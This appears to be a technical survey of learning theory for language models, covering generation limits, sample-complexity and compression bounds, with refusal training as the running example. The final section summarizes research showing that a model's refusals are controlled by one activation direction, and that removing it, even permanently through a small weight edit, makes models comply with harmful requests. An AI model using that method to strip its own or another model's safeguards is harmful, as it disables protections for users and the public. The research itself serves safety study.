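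In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most collections of languages, a learner that sees only valid examples cannot achieve full breadth, which means eventually being able to produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones. The proof covers a large class of models, including those that generate text one token at a time. If the learner also receives invalid strings labelled as such, full breadth becomes possible for every countable collection.

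Labelled errors make the same difference when the task is to detect false statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that is given valid statements and must decide whether a given model ever produces anything invalid. They showed that with valid examples alone, this is exactly as hard as identifying the language, and so impossible for most collections of languages. Adding labelled false statements makes it possible for every countable collection. Both papers present this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, which tells a model what it got wrong. Like the original theorem, though, these results concern what happens eventually, and they do not establish how many labelled errors a developer should collect.

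A learner can achieve partial breadth without any labelled errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) recounts Kleinberg and Fan Wei's proof that, for every countable collection, a learner can produce at least half of the target language. Half is the best possible guarantee because the adversary may reveal the other half first, and a string no longer counts as new once it has been revealed. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that if the learner may repeat known strings in any fixed fraction of its outputs, however small, it can cover the whole language with a proportion of errors that tends to zero.

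Tolerating occasional errors can also increase breadth. Strauss and colleagues considered an adversary that permanently withholds most of the language. As the revealed part shrinks towards nothing, the guaranteed breadth of a learner that must eventually stop making errors shrinks too, but a learner that may keep making errors at a rate falling towards zero can still cover nearly everything. Panigrahi and colleagues found that errors are unavoidable for some uncountable collections. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection that a learner can generate from at that rate but no lower. For at least one collection, the adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a valid string.

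Valid text, such as a correct recipe for a nerve agent, can still be harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a variant called safe language generation, introduced by Anastasopoulos and colleagues in 2026, in which the learner must produce strings from the target language while avoiding a harmful subset. Unlabelled examples of the whole language cannot be enough, because the learner would see identical data in two worlds that differ only in which strings are harmful, much as two people with different preferences can behave identically. A developer could remove all harmful text from the examples, making the target language entirely harmless. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem then applies, and the learner will eventually produce only harmless text, though the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes or guarantee that the output will cover the full range of harmless strings.

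## Bounds that depend on the data distribution

PAC guarantees restrict the rules a learner considers but allow any distribution of prompts. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests faces only one distribution, and on that distribution the model may need far fewer examples. Several kinds of bound that take the distribution into account explain why learning is often much faster than in the worst case, but nearly all of them contain a quantity the developer does not know in advance.

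### How the worst case changes with the sample size

Suppose a harmful prompt makes up a share p of the traffic, and a model complies with it until it has been trained on an example of refusing it. After n examples, the prompt is still missing from the training data with probability (1 − p)^n, so the model's expected error is p(1 − p)^n. For any fixed p, this error falls exponentially as n grows. If p is 1%, the expected error is 0.37% after 100 examples and about 0.00004% after 1,000.

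A distribution-free bound must hold for the worst value of p, the prompt's share of the data, and that value depends on the number of examples, n. The worst p is about 1% for 100 examples and about 0.1% for 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the worst p gives an expected error of 0.037%, more than 800 times the error for a prompt with a 1% share. The worst-case error falls only as about 0.37/n, although no single value of p produces a learning curve of that shape.

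*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the PAC rate as the upper envelope of the learning curves for all distributions. In practice, the data source is fixed and the developer chooses how much data to collect. To observe the PAC rate, an experimenter would have to measure learning curves for many distributions and keep only the worst result at each sample size.

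### A known distribution

The simplest alternative is to assume that the learner knows how often each prompt occurs, but not the correct response. The distance between two refusal rules is the probability that they disagree on a random prompt. A set of rules is an ε-cover of a class if every rule in the class is within ε of some member of the set. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai proved in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991) that a class is learnable under a known distribution exactly when it has a finite ε-cover for every positive ε.

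Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, sets out the sample sizes that follow from their work. If N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover, a sufficient number of examples is

(32/ε) × ln(N(ε/2)/δ)

and no learner can succeed with fewer than log2((1 − δ) × N(2ε)).

The upper bound comes from a learner that lists an ε/2-cover before it sees any labels, then returns the member with the fewest mistakes on the examples. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) proves this bound. At least one member of the cover has a true error of at most ε/2. With enough examples, it is very likely that this member's error rate on the sample is below 2ε/3 and that every member with a true error above ε has a sample error rate above 2ε/3. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient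 than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) explains that the lower bound holds because the labels are the only source of information about the correct rule. Each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so telling N rules apart takes about log2 N labels.

Knowing the data distribution can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a class can label a billion prompts in every possible way, so its VC dimension is a billion. Without knowledge of the distribution, a learner needs at least 3 billion examples for 1% error. If 1,000 of those prompts are known to make up 99.5% of the traffic, rules that differ only on the other prompts disagree on at most 0.5% of the traffic. A cover then needs no more than 2^1000 rules, and about 2.2 million examples are enough at 95% confidence. If the 1,000 prompts are equally common, the lower bound is about 860 examples, so the true requirement could be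 much smaller than 2.2 million.

The choice of learner also matters more than in the PAC setting, where any rule that fits enough data is good enough. Kulkarni gives an example in which the inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class contains every finite set of points as well as the whole interval. If the correct answer is "yes" everywhere, the rule "yes only for the points in the training data" fits any sample, but its error is 100%. The equivalent for a language model would be to refuse the exact prompts it was trained on and no others. A learner that uses a cover only has to choose between "always yes" and "almost never yes", and it needs just one example to do so.

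Knowing the distribution doesn't always help. Kulkarni proved that for any class of VC dimension d, there is a distribution under which the cover size grows exponentially with d. The logarithm of the cover size in the formula is then proportional to d, much as in the distribution-free case.

Developers usually know something about future prompts without knowing the exact distribution. Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class would be learnable over a family of distributions if a single limit on the size of its covers held for every distribution in the family. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) reports that Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues disproved this by finding an unlearnable class that has such a limit. According to *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning* (2023), no single dimension can characterize the learnability of families of distributions as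 VC dimension characterizes learnability in PAC learning.

### Margins between the two labels

Learning is also easier if there is a clear gap between the prompts to refuse and the prompts to answer. Suppose a model represents each prompt as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier uses that vector to decide whether to refuse. If the boundary passes through the origin, the VC dimension is 4,096, which suggests about 400,000 examples for 1% error, ignoring constants. If every prompt lies at least a distance γ (the margin) from the best boundary, the bound no longer depends on the number of dimensions.

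A short proof uses the perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s. The algorithm starts with a weight vector w = 0. Each time it misclassifies a prompt, it adds the prompt's vector to w if the correct action is to refuse and subtracts it if the correct action is to comply. Assume the prompt vectors have length at most 1.

1. Each mistake moves w by at least γ in the direction perpendicular to the best boundary. After k mistakes, the length of w is at least kγ.
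2. The algorithm makes a correction only when w gives the wrong answer, so the correction never points in the same general direction as w. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most 1 each time, and after k mistakes the length is at most √k.
3. Together these give kγ ≤ √k, so k ≤ 1/γ^2.

With a margin of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether the vectors have 4,096 dimensions or 4 million. Over 10,000 random prompts, its average error rate during training is therefore at most 1%.

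This argument uses only the lengths of the vectors and the margin. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (Sabato, 2012) improves on it by using how much the data vary in each direction. Its margin-adapted dimension is the smallest k for which removing k directions leaves vectors with an average squared length of at most kγ^2, where γ is the margin. If the average squared length is 1 and 20 directions account for 80% of it, a margin of 0.1 gives a dimension of 20 instead of 100. The upper bounds hold for any distribution, and the matching lower bounds hold for distributions with thin tails and independent features. For those distributions, the dimension comes close to the number of examples needed.

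Some prompts, such as questions about mixing cleaning products, will lie near the boundary, so a useful bound has to allow for them. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor published the first margin bounds in 1999. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proved the first margin bound that is asymptotically tight in the trade-off between the margin, the share of training examples that achieve that margin, the failure probability and the number of examples.

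### Three shapes of learning curve

Bousquet and colleagues took a more general approach, which they call universal learning. They ask how fast the expected error falls on each fixed distribution as the number of examples, n, grows. A class is learnable at a rate R(n) if some algorithm has an expected error of at most C × R(cn) on every distribution for which the class contains rules with errors arbitrarily close to zero. The constants C and c may differ between distributions, whereas in PAC learning they must be the same for all.

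"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, apart from trivial classes with one or two rules, the best algorithm's error can fall at only three rates: exponentially in the number of examples n, as 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. "Arbitrarily slowly" means that for any algorithm and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the error is infinitely often at or above that rate. The error still tends to zero, but nobody can predict how quickly.

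The rate that applies depends on a game between the learner and an opponent. In each round, the opponent names a prompt, the learner predicts the correct action, and the opponent announces the answer. The opponent may announce any answer that leaves at least one rule in the class consistent with all the answers so far. A Littlestone tree is a plan for the opponent that specifies the first prompt and the next prompt after each possible sequence of answers. Every path through the tree agrees with some rule in the class.

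If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree, the opponent can force the learner to make a mistake in every round. Otherwise, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against any opponent. Bousquet and colleagues showed that the best rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.

A VCL tree, named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone, is a stronger plan for the opponent. It has one prompt in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and the class must allow every combination of answers in each round. If a class has an infinite VCL tree, learning can be arbitrarily slow. If it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the best rate is 1/n.

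Threshold rules illustrate the difference between the two faster rates. Each rule labels a number "yes" if it is at or above a cutoff. The class of these rules has VC dimension 1 on both the whole numbers and the real numbers, so PAC theory gives the same bounds for both.

If the cutoff is a whole number, a single "yes" leaves finitely many possible cutoffs. For example, a "yes" for 1,000 puts the cutoff between 1 and 1,000, and a learner that follows the majority of the remaining cutoffs makes at most nine more mistakes. There is no infinite tree, but there is also no fixed limit on mistakes, because the opponent could have started with a larger number. With random data, the learner can identify the cutoff after seeing it and the number just below it. If both numbers can occur in the data, the chance of missing either falls exponentially with the number of examples.

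There is always another real number between any two, so the opponent can ask about 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and keep halving the interval forever. This gives an infinite Littlestone tree. If the data are n random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap around the cutoff has an average width of about 2/n. The learner has to guess where in the gap the cutoff lies, so the best rate is 1/n.

The exponential rate on whole numbers also depends on the algorithm. Hanneke and Xu (2024) found in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that picking an arbitrary rule with the fewest training mistakes guarantees only a 1/n rate in this case. Suppose the correct answer is always "no". A learner that puts its cutoff just above the largest number it has seen is wrong about every larger number. If the distribution has a long tail, the next number is larger than all n training examples with probability about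 1/n. A learner that answers "no" until it has seen a "yes" avoids these errors.

VC dimension does not determine the universal rate. In one of Bousquet and colleagues' examples, the inputs form separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more items, and each rule answers "yes" only to some items within a single block. The VC dimension is infinite because the blocks get larger without limit. But the first example labelled "yes" identifies the block, which leaves a finite number of possible rules, so the error falls exponentially with the number of examples.

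### A shape without a number

These rates describe the shape of a learning curve but do not give a number of examples, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution. For a finite class with a perfect rule, the counting argument again bounds the probability that some imperfect rule fits all n examples by |H|(1 − ε)^n, where ε is now the smallest error rate of any imperfect rule. With a million rules, this bound falls below 1 after about 680 examples if ε is 2%, but only after about 14 million if ε is one in a million. The developer can't calculate ε without knowing both the distribution and the correct rule.

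Every network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, so if one setting of the weights makes no errors, the best learning curve must eventually fall exponentially. But for a model with seven billion weights, even with ε as large as 1%, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about 8 × 10^12 examples. The discretization trick gives the same figure.

When no rule is perfect, the question becomes how fast the learner's error approaches that of the best rule. In their 2025 paper, Hanneke and Xu answered it for learners that minimise training mistakes. The excess error falls exponentially for finite classes, faster than 1/√n for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and possibly arbitrarily slowly for the rest. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, then found the best rates that any learner can achieve. The same two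 trees determine them:

| Class of rules | Rate with a perfect rule | Rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, with no infinite Littlestone tree | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

"Faster than 1/√n" means only that the excess error divided by 1/√n tends to zero, and this can happen as slowly as one likes.

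An algorithm that does well on each fixed distribution may do badly in the worst case. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, studied this conflict for functions that predict a number between 0 and 1, scored by squared error. With M functions to choose from, picking the one with the lowest training error finds a best function with probability at least

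1 − M × e^(−Δ^2 × n/8)

where Δ is the difference in true error between the best function and the next best. For a million functions and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.1 requires about 13,000 examples, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 1.3 million.

In the worst case, the gap is too small to detect, and this method's excess error is of order √(ln M/n). Blending several functions can reduce it to order ln M/n. For example, if the truth is 0.5, predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 each have a squared error of 0.01, while their average has none. Høgsgaard and colleagues showed that Q-aggregation, which accounts for this benefit when setting the weights, achieves both the exponential guarantee and the best worst-case rate. Of the nine methods they compared, only Q-aggregation achieved both in their strongest forms.

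For some infinite lists of functions, any algorithm that reduces the worst-case excess error quickly must be slower to reduce the probability of ending up with a suboptimal function. For instance, if the worst-case excess error falls as 1/√n, that probability can fall only about as fast as e^(−√n), up to constants, instead of e^(−n). These results are for numerical predictions and do not settle the question for yes-or-no decisions such as refusals.

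### Why classical bounds failed for deep networks

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) tested the classical theory in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned to reproduce every label. Its accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted the training data perfectly, but it classified about 86% of new images correctly.

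A bound that depends only on the class of functions, the number of examples and the training error is the same for the true labels and the random labels. It must hold for the random labels, so it cannot guarantee an error much below 90%, which makes it vacuous for the true labels too. Lyle (2022) writes in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that deep networks can express so many functions that the traditional analysis gives vacuous results.

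A natural response is to consider only the functions that training is likely to produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail. Uniform convergence means that training error is close to true error for every function in a set at once. A simplified version of their construction shows the problem.

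1. Each input has one coordinate equal to its correct label, +1 or −1, and 100,000 coordinates of random noise with a total squared length of about 200. The learner multiplies each of 100 training inputs by its label and adds them up to get its weights.
2. On a new input, the informative coordinate contributes 100 towards the correct answer and the noise typically contributes about 6 either way. The classifier is almost always right.
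3. Now reverse the noise in every training input. The informative coordinate still contributes 100, but the noise contributes about −200, because the weights include that same noise. The classifier gets all 100 altered inputs wrong.
4. The altered dataset was just as likely to occur as the original. A classifier trained on it would be almost perfect on new inputs but wrong on every example in the original dataset.

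A guarantee that covers every function training commonly produces must cover this last classifier, so it must allow training error and true error to differ by almost 100 percentage points. The classifier generalises very well, so the failure is in the method of proof.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) note that Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers only uniform convergence, a linear classifier and one kind of distribution, and ask whether any other type of bound could do better. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of learning algorithm and distribution. Jiang and colleagues tested more than a dozen published bounds in 2020, and none was uniformly tight.

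Gastpar and colleagues proved that this was unavoidable for overparameterized models, roughly those with many more weights than training examples. Their result covers any formula that estimates the true error from the training data, the learned function and the hypothesis class. If the VC dimension is d and there are at most d/2 examples, the estimate is off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in their proof. A language model with a VC dimension of about 2 × 10^11 would have fewer than d/2 examples in any ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

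This is because two algorithms can return the same function for different reasons. Suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way, the correct labelling is random, and the training data cover half of the inputs. One algorithm has the correct labelling built in and returns it, so its error is 0. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the data, so its error is about 1/4, as in the coin-flip proof. The formula gives the same value when both return the same function, so it must be off by at least 1/8 for one of them.

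The 49% figure is based on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, so it does not show that a given bound is loose for a network trained on real data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge other objections, including that a bound may not need to be uniformly tight if its tightness can be checked for the case at hand. The theorem also does not apply to estimates from held-out examples, which measure one model rather than predict how training will turn out.

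A formula that also takes account of the training algorithm can be more accurate. For example, if an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that, in a sufficiently rich class of functions, if an algorithm learns some of the functions well, no estimate of its error can be accurate for all distributions.

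Their example uses parity functions. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input's bits is odd. Any two parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one has a true error of either 0 or 50%. With fewer examples than bits, more than one parity function fits the data. A learner biased towards some of them succeeds if the correct function is one of those and fails otherwise, and the training data can be the same in both cases. For the learners they studied, there are parity tasks on which any estimate of the true error is off by at least 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 14%. In a version with 11 labels instead of two, it is off by at least 45 points with a probability above 40%.

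Neural networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed ones can learn a suitable subset of them by gradient descent, so the result applies to at least some networks. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterized models state which distributions it is meant for, or make explicit assumptions about the training algorithm.

### What a bound for refusals would require

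For refusals, the information about prompts is the easier part to obtain. The distance between two refusal rules is how often they disagree, and a developer can measure this on logged prompts without knowing the correct responses. The measurement is useful only if future prompts come from the same distribution. The developer would also need an upper limit on the cover's size, because nobody can list a cover for a class of networks with billions of weights. Compressing the trained network is one way to obtain that limit.

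If only one prompt in 200 in ordinary traffic is harmful, the cover in the billion-prompt example could leave out every harmful one. The developer would therefore need to know the distribution of harmful prompts separately, which is hard to estimate because they are rare in the logs and the people who write them may disguise their purpose.

The developer would also have to know whether the learner's inductive bias favours the intended refusal policy. That bias depends on the pretrained model as well as the fine-tuning method, so two models given the same examples could have different learning curves.

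The remaining quantities depend on the correct responses. To calculate a margin bound, a developer has to estimate the share of prompts that lie close to the boundary between refusing and complying, which requires labelling prompts, including the ambiguous ones on which annotators disagree most. Calculating an exponential bound requires the gap between the best rule and the next best. Estimating a gap of Δ takes a number of labelled prompts proportional to 1/Δ^2, and the number of examples in Høgsgaard and colleagues' formula also grows as 1/Δ^2. A developer with enough labels to calculate such a bound would already have a substantial part of the data needed to train the model.

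## Bounds calculated for actual language models

Most distribution-specific bounds contain quantities that a developer can find only by labelling a great many prompts. Compression bounds instead depend on how well a model fits its training data and how many bits it takes to encode the model, both of which a developer can measure. Researchers have calculated non-vacuous compression bounds for language models with up to 70 billion weights. For a small change to a pretrained model, the guaranteed accuracy can be within about ten percentage points of the measured accuracy.

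### Unequal weights

The finite-class formula includes the same term, ln|H|, whichever hypothesis the learner returns. A developer can instead give each hypothesis h its own weight, P(h), as long as the weights sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the training data. The derivation does not need a perfect hypothesis.

1. Take a single hypothesis. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its error rate on m random examples is more than t below its true error rate is at most e^(−2mt^2).
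2. The total permitted chance of failure is δ. Instead of dividing it equally, allow hypothesis h a share of δ × P(h).
3. Set e^(−2mt^2) equal to that share and solve for t:

t = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

4. The shares add up to at most δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis therefore has a true error no higher than its training error plus its own value of t.

If every hypothesis has the same weight, 1/|H|, the term ln(1/P(h)) is again ln|H|. Compression bounds give more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. The developer chooses a binary code in which no codeword begins with another, and gives a hypothesis with a codeword of C bits a weight of 2^(−C). These weights never add up to more than 1, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes C × ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. The length of the shortest possible description, the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed,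 but the size of any actual compressed file gives a valid bound.

The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. When a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, the pretrained weights are fixed in advance and add nothing to C, which covers only the change made by fine-tuning. This requires the pretrained model to be independent of the examples used in the bound, so the guarantee does not strictly hold if those examples were in its pretraining text.

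PAC-Bayes theory extends the idea to learners that return a probability distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single one. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the classic form, in which the average true error under Q is at most the average training error plus

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from the weights P, known as the prior. When Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the formula is almost the same as the one derived above.

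### From handwritten digits to LLaMA2-70B

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound on the error of a deep network that classified images of handwritten digits and had many more weights than training examples. The bound applied to a version of the network with random noise added to its weights. Adding noise has much the same effect as compression, because a weight that tolerates noise needs only a few digits of precision.

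Language models raise two further difficulties. The first is that their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the next token, has no upper limit, and Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Researchers solve this by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions. The second is that the tokens in a document are not independent. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues at first treated each document as one example, but there are few documents compared with tokens, so to get a non-vacuous bound for GPT-2 they had to compress the model so much that it wrote ungrammatical text.

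In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one for dependent sequences, so that every token counts as an example. They applied it to publicly available LLaMA2 models, with each weight rounded to two bits, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on loss (bits per token) | Upper bound on next-token error |
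|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst bound because it takes the most bits to describe. Its 70 billion weights, at two bits each, take 1.4 × 10^11 bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term adds about 20 percentage points to the next-token error, compared with about 6 for the smallest model.

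These guarantees limit the loss that the model would have if the next token were drawn again after each context in the dataset, but not its loss on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the loss had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the base versions, since training for dialogue makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A bound on this loss therefore gives no information about whether chat training taught the model to refuse.

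In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the bound changes as models grow under compute-optimal training, which uses about 20 tokens per weight to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. Since this ratio is constant, a model stored at three bits per weight takes up 0.15 bits per training token, whatever its size. In their illustrative calculation, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the bound is about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats.

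Finzi and colleagues then calculated the bound for the Pythia models, with weights rounded to four bits. The bound improved with model size because the loss varied less from token to token and rounding the weights did less damage. The largest term in the gap stayed the same, because it depends on the number of bits per training token, which did not change. They argue that this term should eventually shrink too. They estimated how much information a model takes from its data by adding up how far its loss during training exceeded its final loss. The total grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. At the sizes they tested, however, counting the rounded weights gave a better bound.

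### A bound for reinforcement learning

Next-token loss is a poor measure of most behaviours because they depend on the whole response. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the quality of complete answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to a set of problems, and a program checks each answer and returns a reward, such as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

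A model's answers are partly random, so its average reward on the training problems is uncertain, and the distribution of its answers changes with its weights. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by drawing the random numbers in advance. To choose each token, they add a separate random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the model's score for every token in the vocabulary, and select the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model, and only the model depends on training.

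Suppose there are m training problems, n answers to each, and rewards within a range of width Δ. C is the size in bits of the compressed update to the weights. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every possible update satisfies

true average reward ≥ measured average reward − Δ × (1 + √(1/n)) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

The proof applies the unequal-weights argument twice, each time with half of δ. One application covers the choice of problems and gives the square root. The other covers the m × n independent sets of random numbers and gives the same square root multiplied by √(1/n). The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where the compressed file ends.

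To make C small, Zhu and colleagues trained models in four stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights.

1. They trained a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds to each one the product of two much thinner matrices.
2. They trained a "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers that the student itself had written. The student used TinyLoRA, in which training sets only a few numbers per matrix and fixed random matrices turn these into a full update. With 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, the student had 3,984 trainable numbers.
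3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five values.
4. They compressed the resulting list.

The teacher can be any size, because the bound depends only on the final student and not on the method used to find it. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. Even the smallest form of ordinary LoRA gave a vacuous bound for this model.

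| Domain | Training problems | Compressed update (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 |

Each update takes up less than a kilobyte. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The formula gives a gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy of about 11 points for mathematics and 6 for database queries, which had five times as many problems. Measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 problems instead of the full set accounts for 2.2 points of each gap.

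The datasets were already public when Qwen3.5-4B came out in February 2026, so its pretraining data may have included some of the problems. That would break the condition that the starting model is independent of the examples. Zhu and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that such small updates work as well for much larger models.

### From bits to examples

Solving the formula for m gives the number of examples that is sufficient for a chosen gap. Leaving out the factor for random answers, which tends to 1 as the number of answers per problem grows, and taking rewards between 0 and 1, a gap of g needs

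m = (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2g^2)

For a gap of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the results are as follows.

| Size of the update | Bits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 13 numbers of 16 bits each | 208 | 7,900 |
| 1 kilobyte | 8,192 | 285,000 |
| 1 megabyte | 8,388,608 | 290 million |

Each extra bit requires about 35 more examples, and halving the gap quadruples the total. With 64 answers per problem, as in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, including the omitted factor would raise every figure by 27%.

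The 208-bit update comes from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), which introduced TinyLoRA and used it to train a Qwen model with about seven billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on 13 numbers raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so the formula gives a gap of 10.3 points. If the model also scored 91% on the training problems, its guaranteed accuracy would be about 81%.

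It is less clear how much the model learned. For another set of tests, the paper lists 88% accuracy for the same model without training, so part of the improvement may come from details such as the format of its answers. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did much worse with so few numbers, reaching only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on worked solutions has to store irrelevant details of their wording along with the method. A reward carries at most one bit per answer, but that information is all about whether the answer was right. By the formula, an update 100 times as large (20,800 bits) raises the requirement from 7,900 examples to about 720,000. Like every figure in the table, this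 is enough examples for the guarantee to hold, and the model may need far fewer to learn the task.

### How much information an adaptation needs

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Their evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more data.

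*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the hypothesis measurable. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The task's complexity given a pretrained model is the same measure when the program can use the model's weights without counting them towards its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex without the model but have short programs with it. This definition can accommodate the critics' results, because a short program may be enough for a good score but not for the best possible one.

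The bounds are upper limits, because nobody can compute the shortest program. They come from a search for short programs of three kinds: a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples with code to fine-tune on them, and a small set of added weights. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and added weights at the longest.

The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard translation score. Following detailed instructions required more information, and the models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes.

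Post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, made the programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and one of 25 million bits on instruction following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its scores. This may be partly because the post-training data included the training examples for both tasks.

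The same reasoning applies to refusals if the pretrained model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. C then covers only the instruction to act on that difference, not the information needed to recognise harm. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their method to estimate how much easier a released model makes a dangerous task, but they did not measure a safety task.

### Whether refusal has a short description

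The evidence on refusals comes mainly from studies of models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a prompt. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they compared the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and found a single direction in the space of activations that controlled refusal. The model stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

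A rank-one change to each weight matrix involved, defined completely by two vectors, can make the removal permanent. All these changes use the same direction, so their description is short compared with the model, but it is still long enough that the bound requires many examples. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, storing the direction at 16 bits per number takes 65,536 bits, and the bound then needs about 2.3 million examples to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points.

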